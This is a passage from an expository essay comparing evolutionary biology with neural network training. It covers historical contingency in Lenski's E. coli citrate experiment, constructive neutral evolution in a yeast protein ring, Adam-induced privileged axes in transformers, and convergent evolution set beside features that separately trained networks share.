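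The enabling mutations made mutation to citrate use more likely without making the bacteria mutate more in general. Blount and his colleagues measured the rate of an unrelated mutation in the ancestor and in later bacteria that had produced citrate users, and the two rates were within 1 percent of each other. The later bacteria mutated to citrate use at a rate of about 7 in 10 trillion per cell per generation. The ancestor's rate was at most half that, since more than 8 trillion cells yielded no mutants.

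### The mutations involved

Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, then found the mutation that switched citrate use on. It duplicated a stretch of DNA, placing a copy of *citT*, the gene for a citrate transporter, next to a promoter (a DNA switch) that works when oxygen is present. The first bacteria to use citrate could barely grow on it. When the researchers put this arrangement into a cell from the same lineage that still could not use citrate, it gave an advantage of only 1 percent. Later bacteria carried more copies and grew much better.

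To test for epistasis, researchers gave many copies of the new arrangement to the ancestor and to bacteria from three lineages that had coexisted in the population. All could then grow on citrate, but only bacteria from the lineage that had produced the citrate users grew quickly and consistently. In the replays, 8 of 37 bacteria from that lineage had produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two. At least two earlier mutations therefore probably helped, one before the lineages split and one after.

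The replays also reached citrate use through different mutations. Blount and colleagues examined 19 of the new citrate users and found mutations affecting *citT* in every one. But eight had duplications with different boundaries, six had a mobile piece of DNA inserted beside the gene, and others had large rearrangements.

Quandt and colleagues (2015), in *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation*, later traced part of this dependence on history to an enzyme mutation that helped the bacteria grow on acetate, a waste product of their neighbours. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* explains that access to citrate was harmful before the population adapted to acetate and slightly beneficial afterwards. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, concluded that weak citrate users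 could apparently arise at any time but would lose to rivals with better mutations. By 31,000 generations, mutations with large benefits had become rare, which gave the weak users time to improve.

### Fast evolution under other conditions

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, argued that the long wait for citrate use resulted from Lenski's experimental conditions. They transferred bacteria weekly instead of daily, so the cells used up a little glucose or glycerol and then had only citrate to eat for days. Six of 12 flasks with Lenski's founding strain produced citrate users within nine weeks. Across several strains and methods, the researchers obtained 46 independent mutants, some after 12 generations by their count. They proposed that Lenski's daily transfers had kept washing out weak citrate users.

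Blount and Lenski disputed on Lenski's blog how fast this evolution had been. The count of 12 generations covers only growth on the added glycerol. A single mutant needs about 30 doublings to leave a billion descendants, and a cloudy flask holds more than a billion cells. The mutants from Lenski's strain also remained poor at using citrate.

The lack of other food can't fully explain the speed, either. Citrate was the only food on the plates in the 2008 replays, and the ancestor still produced no visible colony. Weekly transfers probably let a slight ability to use citrate accumulate over several rounds, whereas a plate reveals only mutants that can form a colony.

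Some of the dispute comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* notes that it can mean either that an event is unlikely or that it depends on an earlier one. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is likely to evolve in some environments. This is consistent with the replays, which showed that it depended on earlier mutations under Lenski's conditions. But it means that the importance of history can depend on something as simple as the transfer schedule.

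### Entrenchment

Early parts of a system can become hard to change because later parts depend on them, which is called entrenchment. The same epistasis that makes a later mutation depend on an earlier one also entrenches the earlier one. Suppose mutation A adds $a$ to log fitness, mutation B adds $b$, and the two together add $a+b+e$. Then

$$\text{gain from B}=\begin{cases}b&\text{without A}\\b+e&\text{with A}\end{cases}\qquad\text{cost of losing A}=\begin{cases}a&\text{before B}\\a+e&\text{after B.}\end{cases}$$

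With $a=0.001$, $b=-0.02$ and $e=0.05$, mutation B is harmful without mutation A and helpful with it. Losing A lowers fitness by 0.001 before B arrives and by 0.051 afterwards. If $e$ is zero, neither mutation's effect depends on the other. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* makes the same point about contingency in general.

The flasks in which Lenski's bacteria grow contain citrate by historical accident. In *Multiple long-term, experimentally-evolved populations of Escherichia coli acquire dependence upon citrate*, Leiby, Harcombe and Marx (2012) found that three of the populations that cannot eat citrate have evolved to need it to grow best on glucose, because it helps them obtain iron.

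But early changes are not always permanent. Once the bacteria used citrate well, the enzyme mutation that Quandt and colleagues identified became harmful, and further mutations in the same gene compensated for it.

Trained networks also have parts that other parts depend on. In 2019 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and Yoram Singer reset one layer at a time to its starting weights. In simple digit classifiers, resetting the first layer ruined accuracy, while resetting a later one did little harm. But dependence is less likely to keep a part from changing under gradient descent than under evolution, because gradient descent can adjust the part and everything that relies on it in the same step, while a mutation usually changes only one of them.

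### Random seeds and data order

A random seed usually determines both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. In 2020 Jesse Dodge and colleagues separated the two when fine-tuning a language model by combining many sets of starting weights for the new output layer with many data orders. The two contributed about equally to the variation in test performance.

Studies of training from scratch mostly vary both together. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training followed much the same course in most of them, with a few outliers. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports scores for three seeds of a model with 3 billion weights.

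Models with similar scores can generalise very differently. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the random seed. They then tested the models on sentence pairs in which the subject and object swap places. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

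| Test | Runs | Range across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Average over several tasks, 3-billion-weight model | 3 | 54.0 to 54.5 |
| Grammar, same model | 3 | 1.6 points |
| BERT, ordinary questions | 100 | 83.6 to 84.8% |
| BERT, subject and object swapped | 100 | 0 to 66% |

The BERT runs resemble Lenski's populations, which performed almost equally well on glucose but very differently on maltose. Neither training nor evolution had tested the abilities that varied most.

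Evidence on internal mechanisms is more limited. *Logic Before Language* (2026) compared activity between every pair of layers in a language model and found very similar patterns across three seeds. But the runs seem to have started with the same inner layers, already trained on symbolic data, and networks with different circuits could produce the same pattern. In a much smaller system, Shen and colleagues obtained 64 different circuits from 200 training runs on one task.

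How much a model appears to depend on its random seed can also vary with when in training it is measured. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The predictions began almost uniform, became sharply more alike, then diverged. Larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Some apparent path dependence may therefore be the result of unfinished training. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

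### Branching one training run

Researchers can save a network's weights at any training step, much as Lenski freezes samples of his bacteria. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues trained an image classifier for $k$ steps, copied it, and trained both copies to the end on the same data in different random orders. They then measured how much error rose along the straight line between the two copies' final weights, and counted the network as stable if the rise was less than two percentage points.

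A small digit classifier was stable from the first step. Two classifiers for small photographs became stable after 1.5 to 3 percent of training, and two larger ones, trained on the ImageNet collection, after 17 to 20 percent. Copies that separated earlier reached similar accuracy but ended with a barrier between them. So data order affects which region of weights a network reaches, but only early in training. In 2025 Gül Sena Altıntaş and colleagues found that tiny changes to the weights early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity quickly faded.

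Such a barrier may exist only because the units are in a different order, but the language models that Juneja and colleagues compared did rely on different cues.

### Critical periods

Early training data can also have lasting effects on a network. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes classifiers trained on blurred photographs and then on sharp ones. When the blur lasted 140 epochs (passes through the data), the final error was about 18 percent, compared with 6 percent for networks trained only on sharp images. Networks were most sensitive to blur at around epoch 30, and blur late in training did little or no harm. Networks trained on upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered quickly. The early phase therefore seems to fix low-level features more firmly than the categories built on them.

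*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in artificial networks and shows that they depend on the network's depth and the distribution of the data. These networks undergo none of the chemical changes in the ageing brain that biologists often use to explain critical periods in animals.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose two eyes see the same signal $x$, and each feeds a chain of two weights, so the output is $(a_1a_2+b_1b_2)\,x$. The target is $x$, and all the weights start at 0.01. If both eyes are open, gradient descent treats them alike and each supplies half the output. Now suppose the second eye stays shut until the first supplies 90 percent. With $E=1-a_1a_2-b_1b_2$ for the remaining error, the weights then grow as

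$$\frac{da_1}{dt}=E\,a_2,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=E\,b_2,$$

and likewise for $a_2$ and $b_2$. The second eye's weights are so small that they grow by only about 5 percent before the first eye removes the rest of the error. Both histories lead to a perfect output, but in one of them the second eye contributes almost nothing. No barrier prevents a more equal division. Training stops because the error is gone.

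Engineers sometimes add an early training phase on purpose. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, models that first trained on artificial strings of brackets gained 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points on the average of several tasks across the three seeds. The effect on grammar ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports much less consistent results for smaller models. Each setup was run three times, and some runs learned more efficiently after the extra phase while others learned less efficiently, so a single run could easily have given the wrong sign.

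### Comparing the replays

Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, distinguish experiments that repeat evolution from identical starts from those that first give populations different histories. Training experiments include both kinds:

| Experiment | Held fixed | Varied | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski's twelve populations | Ancestor and conditions | Mutations and drift | Similar fitness, or citrate use |
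| Replays from frozen bacteria | Food and temperature | Starting generation, new mutations | Any growth on citrate |
| Different seeds | Architecture and data | Starting weights and data order | Similar scores or predictions |
| Branched training runs | Weights at step $k$, and data | Later data order | No barrier on the straight path |
| Early blur | Architecture and later images | Early images | Similar final accuracy |

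Networks with identical starting weights and different data orders are the closest match to Lenski's twelve populations. Giving each network different starting weights is more like founding each population from a different strain. The replays and the branched runs also had nearly opposite aims, since Blount and his colleagues looked for the point at which an outcome became possible, while Frankle and colleagues looked for the point after which chance no longer changed it.

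How repeatable either process appears depends on what counts as the same outcome. Lenski's twelve populations have nearly the same fitness on glucose, but only one evolved the ability to use citrate, and their exact mutations mostly differ. Citrate use isn't path dependence in the strict sense, because the population that evolved it gained a new food source and so did not end with the same performance as the others.

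Even when separate training runs develop the same structure, the task may not require it. Blount argues that outcomes may repeat only because a shared history has already ruled out the alternatives. All twelve bacterial populations inherited the same genome, and training runs that differ only in their seeds share the same architecture, optimiser and training data.

### Selection theorems that hold for some runs

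Path dependence does not affect a selection theorem that covers every possible outcome. For example, history may determine whether a system cancels constant disturbances with a feedback or feedforward loop, but the internal model principle requires an integral either way.

Other regularities hold for only a share $q$ of runs. If $n$ independent runs all have a property, the data are compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any share above

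$$q=0.05^{1/n}.$$

If a mechanism appears in all three seeds tested, the share of runs that develop it could still be as low as 37 percent. If it appears in all of ten seeds, this lower bound rises to 74 percent, and with all of 100 seeds, to 97 percent. One success in twelve, as with citrate, is compatible with any share from 0.2 to 38 percent. Three seeds of a language model are therefore enough to estimate a typical score but provide little evidence about whether a mechanism is universal.

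A share also applies only to a particular procedure. Weekly transfers produced citrate users in half the flasks of Lenski's strain, so a theorem about such shares would have to assume a particular transfer schedule. For a network, it would have to assume a particular optimiser, distribution of starting weights and order of training phases. A theorem could also be conditional, predicting a property only for runs that have already reached a certain state. Researchers could test such a conditional theorem by branching many runs from checkpoints before and after that state and counting how often the property appears.

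## Structure that no selection pressure explains: a yeast protein ring and the axes favoured by Adam

A long series of mutations let Lenski's bacteria use a new food source, but mutations can also make an organism depend on parts that never gave it an advantage. The best-tested example is a ring of proteins in a pump that moves protons across membranes to acidify compartments of the cell. In animals and most other eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), the ring contains one copy of the protein Vma16 and several copies of Vma3. The ring in fungi also contains a third protein, Vma11, and the pump fails if any of the three is missing. This does not mean that adding Vma11 improved the pump.

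### Rebuilding an ancient ring

Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, tested this by rebuilding the ring as it was before Vma11 existed. They compared all 139 known sequences from this protein family, inferred the family tree, and calculated which ancestral sequences were most likely to have produced the modern ones. The tree shows that Vma3 and Vma11 come from a single gene that duplicated about 800 million years ago or earlier.

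The researchers then synthesised genes for the ancestral proteins and put them into yeast that lacked some of its own ring proteins. Yeast without a working pump can't grow when calcium is high, so growth in high calcium shows whether the ancestral proteins can replace the missing ones.

| Protein added | Yeast without Vma3 | Yeast without Vma11 | Yeast without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestor before the duplication | Grows | Grows | Grows partly |
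| Early Vma3 | Grows | Does not grow | |
| Early Vma11 | Does not grow | Grows | |
| Early Vma3 and early Vma11 | | | Grows |

The single ancestor could do both jobs, and after the duplication each copy lost one of them. The partial growth in the first row may reflect a poor fit between an ancient protein and modern Vma16. When Finnigan and colleagues also supplied the ancestral Vma16, yeast lacking all three modern proteins grew.

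When the ancestral proteins were tethered to one side or the other of Vma16, the single ancestor worked on both sides, early Vma3 on only one, and early Vma11 only on the other. Each copy had lost a binding surface that the other kept. One mutation from the Vma11 lineage stopped the ancestor from replacing Vma3, and one from the Vma3 lineage greatly reduced its ability to replace Vma11.

The first of these mutations also made the ancestor a better substitute for Vma11, so specialisation may have brought some benefit. The tests covered only growth and acidity in the laboratory. But the losses alone can explain why fungi need three proteins.

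### How useless complexity accumulates

A short calculation shows how often a duplication could end this way without any benefit. Suppose a gene has two abilities. In each copy, mutations remove each ability at rate $a$ and disable the whole copy at rate $k$. A loss is harmless as long as the other copy still has the ability. Both copies become essential if the first loss to spread removes one ability and the second removes the other ability from the other copy. The probability is

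$$\frac{2a}{2a+k}\times\frac{a}{2a+k},$$

or about 22 percent if $k=a$. Otherwise one copy disappears and a single gene does both jobs again.

*Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) reviews the general theory, which Arlin Stoltzfus proposed in 1999. Constructive neutral evolution begins with a spare capacity, such as a second copy of a gene. The spare makes some otherwise harmful mutations harmless, through epistasis, so they can spread by drift. Mutations that destroy an ability are more common than those that create or restore one, so the system tends to become more dependent on the spare. Once it is dependent, selection removes mutations that would break the spare, which entrenches it. The theory is still mostly verbal, and Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues regard most proposed examples as speculative.

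*Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* identifies at least eight other duplications that resemble the split between Vma3 and Vma11, so complexity of this kind can arise repeatedly. Repetition alone is weak evidence that the complexity is beneficial, because the same losses can easily follow any duplication of such a gene.

Proteins can also become dependent on one another without gene duplication. The Max Planck Society's *Molecular time travel* (2020) describes experiments by Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues on steroid hormone receptors, which bind in pairs. The reconstructed ancient receptors worked no better in pairs than alone, yet pairing has lasted for 450 million years. Pairing hides part of each protein's surface from water. Mutations that make the hidden surface oily would harm a single protein but are harmless in a pair, so they accumulate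 until the protein can no longer function alone. Biologists call this the hydrophobic ratchet.

*An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* supports the idea that many proteins gain no biochemical function from binding to copies of themselves. It also reports that evolution has conserved most of the surfaces where they bind. Both can be true because selection can preserve a surface whose exposure would now be harmful, even if the pairing never helped.

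### The drift limit

The mutations in such a process need not be perfectly neutral, since drift can also spread slightly harmful ones if the population is small enough. The size that matters is the effective population size $N_e$, which is the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. In a species with two copies of each gene, let $s$ be the effect of one copy of a mutation on fitness. Compared with a neutral mutation, its chance of spreading to the whole population is larger or smaller by a factor of about

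$$\frac{4N_es}{1-e^{-4N_es}}.$$

Selection has little effect once $s$ is well below $1/(2N_e)$ in size. At exactly that size, a helpful mutation spreads 2.3 times as often as a neutral one and a harmful mutation 0.31 times as often. The limit is 0.00005 for an $N_e$ of 10,000, and 0.000000005 for an $N_e$ of 100 million. The table gives the chance that a harmful mutation spreads, as a share of the chance for a neutral one:

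| Cost of the mutation | $N_e$ = 10,000 | $N_e$ = 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 7% | almost 0 |
| $10^{-5}$ | 81% | almost 0 |
| $10^{-8}$ | nearly 100% | 7% |
| $10^{-9}$ | nearly 100% | 81% |

Real species cover nearly this whole range. *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes* (Lewin and Eyre-Walker, 2026) estimates $N_e$ for 120 species, from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88.3 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*.

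Michael Lynch and John Conery argued in 2003 that drift explains much of the complexity of genomes. Extra DNA is usually slightly harmful, so it accumulates in small populations, where selection is too weak to remove it. According to *Did Genetic Drift Drive Increases in Genome Complexity?*, their strongest evidence came from about 30 groups of organisms, in which effective population size ($N_e$) multiplied by the mutation rate accounted for 66 percent of the variation in genome size.

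But related species resemble one another in both population size and genome size, so they are not independent data points. Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that $N_e$ explained 53 percent of the variation in genome size before they corrected for this, but only 2 percent afterwards, which was not significant. Marino, Debaecker and colleagues (2025), in *Effective population size does not explain long-term variation in genome size*, likewise found no support for Lynch's explanation in 807 animal species.

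The drift limit itself is better supported. *Drift and Genome Complexity Revisited* accepts the theory and disputes only how much of the variation it explains. Lewin and Eyre-Walker also found signs of weaker selection in species with small $N_e$ after accounting for differences between sexual and asexual species. So a small population makes useless structure possible, but it isn't evidence that any particular structure is useless.

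### The dispute over adaptation

In 1979 Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised biologists for dividing organisms into separate features and inventing a benefit for each. They compared some features to spandrels, the roughly triangular spaces that form wherever a dome rests on arches, whether or not anyone wants to decorate them. A feature may also spread by drift, or because it is linked to another feature that selection favours. Stoltzfus (2012) complains that when a proposed benefit fails, adaptationists revise the benefit or redefine the feature, and can do so indefinitely.

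Ernst Mayr replied in 1983 that Gould and Lewontin's alternatives all involved natural selection and so belonged to a properly conducted adaptationist programme. Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober later proposed a test in which selection sufficiently explains a trait if a model with selection alone predicts it about as well as one that also includes drift, mutation and other factors.

In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick objects that this test settles only some questions. Suppose drift carries part of a population across a fitness valley, and selection then spreads the better variant through the rest of it. A model with selection alone predicts the right outcome but does not explain how the population came to have that variant. Novick argues that adaptationism always depends on a prior judgement that adaptation is the central question in evolutionary biology. This seems right about Mayr's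 reply, which treats the other causes as important only for what they reveal about selection.

Selection now removes yeast without Vma11, which explains why the protein persists but not why the fungal ring came to need it. To predict whether another system will have a similar part, we need to know how that need arose. A part that arose because it was useful could recur in any system with the same task, whereas a dependence that began with gene duplication should recur only where something like duplication occurs.

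Still, adaptationists have good reason to keep looking for benefits, because they sometimes find them. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues describe a reconstruction of how haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, evolved. Its ancestors may have started to pair without any benefit, but the next step, from two units to four, immediately gave the protein useful new properties.

### Special axes in transformers

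Trained networks also contain regularities that look as if they must have a purpose. In a transformer, the layers communicate through the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). Each layer reads the list $x$ through a matrix $W$. If $R$ is any rotation, then

$$(WR^{\mathsf T})(Rx)=Wx,$$

so engineers could rotate the list, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same outputs. With a small exception in the normalisation step, the architecture gives no coordinate a special role. We would therefore expect each feature to be spread over many coordinates. Yet Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large models reach values up to 20 times as large as any other.

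Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million weights. Their main measure was kurtosis, which for a list of $d$ numbers with an average near zero is

$$\frac{\frac1d\sum_i x_i^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}.$$

Kurtosis should be 3 if features point in random directions. In this model's lists of 1,280 numbers, a single value 20 times the typical size raises the kurtosis to about 74. The kurtosis of the model's activity was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same activity.

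The researchers first suspected that the normalisation step caused the outliers. They replaced it with a version that treats all directions alike, but the outliers remained. Next they considered rounding errors, which arise because computers store numbers with limited precision. Rotating the finished model hardly changed its loss, which counts against this explanation.

Finally, they trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the special axes disappeared from the residual stream. When all the layers shared one rotation, the outliers reappeared inside the layers, along the axes in which the computer stored the weights, but they almost vanished when each layer had its own rotation. So the special axes were unnecessary for good performance, and their cause had something to do with how training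 treats individual weights.

### Why Adam favours axes

Adam seemed the most likely cause, because it rescales the step for each weight separately. Suppose two weights start at zero and must satisfy $a+2b=5$. The gradient for $b$ is always twice the gradient for $a$, so plain gradient descent ends at $(1, 2)$. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. This cancels the factor of two, so the weights reach a different exact solution, at about $(1.67, 1.67)$.

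If we rotate the axes so that the gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves only along that axis and reaches $(1, 2)$, the same solution as gradient descent. So Adam's solution depends on the choice of axes, unlike gradient descent's.

Elhage and colleagues attributed the special axes to Adam only provisionally, because they never trained a model with SGD. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* made that comparison and found no special axes in the SGD-trained model. In a comment on that work, Diego Caples guesses that the axes would persist if training began with Adam and switched to SGD, because SGD does not push a model toward or away from them. Engineers have also nearly eliminated the outliers by training models with a version of Adam that rotates the gradients before rescaling them.

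If a loss landscape has a single minimum, optimisers differ only in how fast they reach it. Neural networks have many minima, so Pascanu and colleagues argue that engineers should design optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution, much as they design architectures. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) reports that a small transformer's weights drift slowly along a few directions during training, and attributes this drift to the optimiser.

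### Leftovers and noise

Starting weights can also leave traces in a trained model. *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2-scale transformers* attributes one strange coordinate of the residual stream to a small variation at initialisation. Weight decay removes such traces slowly. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a weight that has no effect on the loss keeps 74 percent of its starting value after 10,000 steps and 5 percent after 100,000.

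Minibatch noise creates a rough counterpart to the drift limit. Suppose that one weight's gradient has an average of $m$ and varies between training examples with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $n$ examples, SGD's steady movement is proportional to $nm$ and its random movement to $\sigma\sqrt n$. The steady part is larger only when

$$n>\left(\frac{\sigma}{m}\right)^2.$$

If the variation is a thousand times the average, this takes about a million examples. So the number of examples limits how small an effect training can act on, much as $N_e$ does for selection.

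Adam enlarges the steps from tiny gradients, so weights that hardly matter move randomly by larger amounts. With a learning rate of 0.0003, pure noise moves such a weight by about 0.03 in 10,000 steps, while weights in a language model often start at around 0.02. A large change in a weight is therefore poor evidence that the weight matters, as is also true under evolution strategies, where weights drift randomly.

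### Testing whether structure is useful

The usual way to test whether a part has a function is to remove it, but this can be misleading. Yeast without Vma11 loses its pump. Dettmers and colleagues found that setting a few outlier coordinates to zero made a language model's predictions far worse. The features in those coordinates clearly matter to the finished model. But removal doesn't show that the model benefits from having them aligned with particular axes, or that the pump benefits from having a third protein.

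A better comparison is with a working system that never had the structure, such as the ancestral ring or the models trained with rotations. For trained networks, changing the optimiser is often the easiest way to make this comparison. If the structure disappears and performance stays the same, the task does not require it. The task may not require it even if the structure remains, because the two optimisers may share a bias.

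A null model estimates how much structure would appear without any pressure towards it. Chapel and de Boer (2026), in *Evolutionary Simulations Reveal Role for Genomic Recombination*, simulated populations in which 20 regulatory proteins controlled 200 other genes and one another. Their measure of complexity was high when many proteins shared control of each gene. Over a million generations, complexity levelled off at about 0.55, with or without recombination and in both constant and changing environments. This plateau is not evidence that selection favoured that level, because complexity reached it even sooner when Chapel and de Boer chose parents at random, so that fitness had no effect.

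The null model has to match the claim being tested. An untrained network shows what the architecture and starting weights produce by themselves. A network trained on randomly shuffled labels also shows the effects of the optimiser, but its labels contain no real pattern to learn. If a regularity is as strong in that network as in the normally trained one, the structure of the task isn't needed to explain it. The regularity could still be useful, however, because shuffled labels force the network to memorise, and a regularity that helps with memorising could appear in both networks.

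## Convergent evolution and the features that separately trained networks share

A proof can show that a task requires a structure, as it does for integral feedback, but most structures have no such proof. Biologists often rely instead on convergent evolution, in which unrelated lineages evolve the same solution to a problem. When this happens, the problem may have few other solutions. Researchers reason in the same way when separately trained networks develop the same feature. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the lineages or training runs were.

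### Camera eyes

Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image on a retina of light-sensitive cells. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple eyespots. Fish and octopuses also both have lenses that bend light more strongly at the centre than at the edge, which corrects the blur that a uniform spherical lens would produce.

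Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes differ in their wiring and materials. The vertebrate retina grows out of the brain and has a blind spot. The cephalopod eye forms from folded skin, and its nerve fibres leave from the back of the retina, so an octopus has no blind spot. The two retinas use different types of light-sensitive cell, and the transparent proteins in the lenses have different origins. The eyes are therefore most alike in their optics, where physical laws allow the fewest designs.

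The two lineages also inherited some of the same parts. Powell and Mariscal (2015), in *Convergent evolution as natural experiment*, note that both types of light-sensitive cell probably existed in the common ancestor, and that a shared gene, Pax-6, triggers eye development in animals as different as vertebrates and arthropods. They argue that the camera eye still evolved separately in each lineage, because Pax-6 starts eye development without determining the shape of the lens or retina. So camera eyes are good evidence about what evolves once animals have light-sensitive cells, but not about whether such cells were likely to evolve.

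### Prestin in bats and whales

Echolocating bats and toothed whales evolved sonar separately, and both hear very high frequencies. Mammals amplify faint sounds with prestin, a motor protein in the outer hair cells of the inner ear. The Scientist's *Sonar links bats and whales* reports that two research teams found matching changes in this protein. One team compared 18 bat species with a sperm whale, four dolphins and several baleen whales, which do not echolocate. The matching changes are so numerous that a family tree based on prestin alone wrongly places dolphins among the echolocating bats. At position 7, for example, threonine replaced the amino acid asparagine in both echolocating bats and toothed whales, a change that *Detecting Convergence of Amino Acid Physicochemical Properties* links to better high-frequency hearing.

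Some matches will occur by chance. Prestin has about 740 positions. If two lineages each changed 20 of them at random, to any of the 19 other amino acids, we would expect only 0.03 identical changes. But if only 50 positions could change without harm, each to one of two alternatives, we would expect four. Constraints on a protein can produce matches unrelated to echolocation.

This problem affected the first genome-wide search for convergence, which reported more than 100 candidate sites. According to *WGCCRR*, later analyses found no genome-wide excess of convergence linked to echolocation. The cow, a relative of whales that does not echolocate, served as a control and shared about as many changes with bats as the dolphin did.

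The case for prestin is stronger because researchers also tested what the changes do. In laboratory cells, the matching changes accounted for similarities in how bat and whale prestin work. When researchers rebuilt ancestral whale prestin, the version from the first toothed whales worked like that of living echolocators, while the version from the earlier ancestor of all whales worked like that of other mammals.

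In another hearing gene, *Cdh23*, the matches do not simply follow ancestry. *Parallel Evolution of Auditory Genes for Echolocation in Bats and Toothed Whales* reports 21 identical changes in both the dolphin lineage and one group of echolocating bats, but only four in both that bat group and a second echolocating group.

All mammals inherit prestin, however, so bats and whales both evolved changes to a protein they already had. Their convergence suggests there are few ways to adapt a mammal's ear to high frequencies, but not that every sonar system needs something like prestin.

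### Necessity and contingency

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris takes convergence as evidence that evolution is largely predictable. He thinks natural selection reaches the same few solutions from many starting points, so historical accidents make little difference in the end. Stephen Jay Gould argued the opposite. He imagined replaying the history of life from about 500 million years ago, when many strange animals lived alongside the ancestors of modern groups. He thought chance largely decided which of them survived, and that different survivors would have led to a radically different living world.

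Powell and Mariscal point out that much of the evidence against Gould does not address his claim. He accepted that physics favours certain general forms, such as a streamlined body in fast swimmers, but denied that detailed body plans would recur. His view also predicts frequent repetition, because lineages that inherit the same way of developing tend to respond alike to the same pressure. Sticklebacks in isolated lakes, for example, have repeatedly lost their pelvic armour by switching off the same gene. Powell and Mariscal call such cases "Gouldian repetitions" and do not count them as true convergence.

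Biologists who study convergence give more weight to a few cases from distant lineages than to many from close relatives. Insects have evolved ears with a vibrating membrane more than 20 times, but the most informative comparison is between insects and vertebrates, because the two groups build similar ears through very different developmental mechanisms.

### Shared biases and missing failures

A short calculation shows how much a shared bias weakens the evidence. Suppose a lineage always evolves a certain structure if its problem requires it, and does so with probability 0.2 if not. If $n$ independent lineages all have the structure, that result is $1/0.2^n$ times as likely if the structure is required as if it isn't. Now add a 10 percent chance that the lineages inherited a bias that leads them all to the structure even when the problem does not require it. The ratio falls to

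$$\frac{1}{0.1+0.9\times0.2^n}.$$

| Lineages that all have the structure | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a possible shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 95 trillion | 10.0 |

Because the lineages might share the bias, adding more of them cannot raise the ratio above 10. Stronger evidence has to come from lineages that are unlikely to share it.

Lists of convergent cases also leave out the failures. If 100 lineages face a problem and each has a 5 percent chance of evolving some structure, there is a 96 percent chance that at least two will evolve it, even though a typical lineage won't. Powell and Mariscal mention that about 70 lineages with eyespots never evolved a lens. They argue that this does not support Gould's claim that such outcomes would hardly recur in thousands of replays. That seems right, but predicting what one trained network contains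 requires knowing the share of runs that develop a structure, which means counting failures as well as successes. The failures must be at the same task, because an animal that only needs to tell light from dark has no use for a lens.

### Edge detectors

One of the best-known shared features is the edge detector, which appears in the early layers of image networks and responds where brightness changes. In its simplest form, it has weights of −1 and 1 on two neighbouring pixels, so it outputs zero on an even surface and a large value at a boundary. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges at particular angles. Image classifiers trained by gradient descent usually develop similar units in their first layer.

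The agreement extends beyond classifiers. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained a model to reconstruct small patches of natural photographs with as few active units as possible. It also developed edge detectors, even though it had no labels, so neither the classification task nor its loss can be the whole explanation. The systems share natural images as input, and edges describe such images efficiently. Edge detectors should therefore appear in most networks that learn from natural images, but there is no reason to expect them where the data have no edges.

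### Whether large models converge

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a much broader claim that as models become more capable, they converge on a shared representation of the world, even if some learn from text and others from images. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), Huh and colleagues tested this by measuring whether different models place the same items close together in their internal activity, and found that more capable models agreed more.

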